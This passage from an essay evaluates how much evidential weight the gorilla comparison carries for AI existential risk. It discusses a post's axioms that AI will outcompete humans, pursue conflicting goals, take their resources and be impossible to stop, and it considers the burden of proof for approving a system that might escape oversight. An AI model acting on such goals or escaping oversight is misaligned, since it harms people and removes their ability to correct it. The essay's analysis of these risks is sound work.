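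*Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence*, a web post, goes furthest. It argues from five axioms that AI will become smarter than people, outcompete them, have goals that conflict with theirs, take resources they need, and be impossible to stop. It says AI will be impossible to stop because human decision-making cannot defeat more intelligent decision-making. This reason is very close to L, and the post treats it as plainly true. If P(L) is 1, P(H) is 0.95 with or without the animals, so the comparison is no more useful as evidence to someone who holds this view than to the commenter who gives it zero bits.

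All five axioms also have to be true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be only about a third. They are probably not independent, since an AI that outcompetes people would also be harder to stop, so the combined chance would be higher, though still far from certainty.

### The burden of proof

Some people who admit that the comparison is weak still think it shifts the burden of proof. They might say that nobody has seen a less capable species oversee a more capable one, so anyone who expects people to manage it should have to show how. *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* argues this way, calling AI risk the ordinary claim and the idea of safe AI the extremist one. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* records the opposite suggestion, that the burden could be high for an event as implausible as the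 destruction of humanity.

These two sides could argue indefinitely, because both are using the burden of proof to express how likely they already think disaster is. Hahn and Oaksford (2007) draw a useful distinction in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*. A court needs a threshold for the evidence because it has to make a practical decision. In many other discussions, people only want to know how far to raise or lower their confidence, and whether it passes a threshold need not matter.

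The burden of proof therefore has no obvious bearing on how likely H is. An argument worth 0.16 bits moves the probability by 0.16 bits, whichever side bears that burden.

The burden of proof matters to a government deciding whether to let a company build superintelligence. Suppose the government thinks that allowing a system that escapes oversight would be nine times as bad as blocking one that people could have overseen. It should then allow the project only if P(H) is below 0.1. The company has to provide strong evidence of safety because of the factor of nine, which doesn't depend on any comparison with animals. Similarly, criminal courts demand strong proof because people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, and they would think so even if most defendants were guilty.

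With that threshold, the comparison rarely changes the decision. Someone at 0.565 would refuse permission before hearing about gorillas and would still refuse at 0.59 or 0.78. Someone at 0.02 would give permission either way, unless the comparison were far stronger than it seems to be. But an official very near the threshold, at 9.5%, who gained 0.16 bits from the comparison would move to 10.5% and change the decision. Other evidence just as weak could also change a decision this close to the threshold, including evidence in the company's favour.

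If a company's only argument is that humans will always be in charge, the gorilla comparison can still refute it. But the company's critics can't then treat the lack of a good argument for safety as proof of danger. The government's estimate of the danger would still depend on the rest of its evidence, and it could ask the company for test results relevant to the system the company wants to build.
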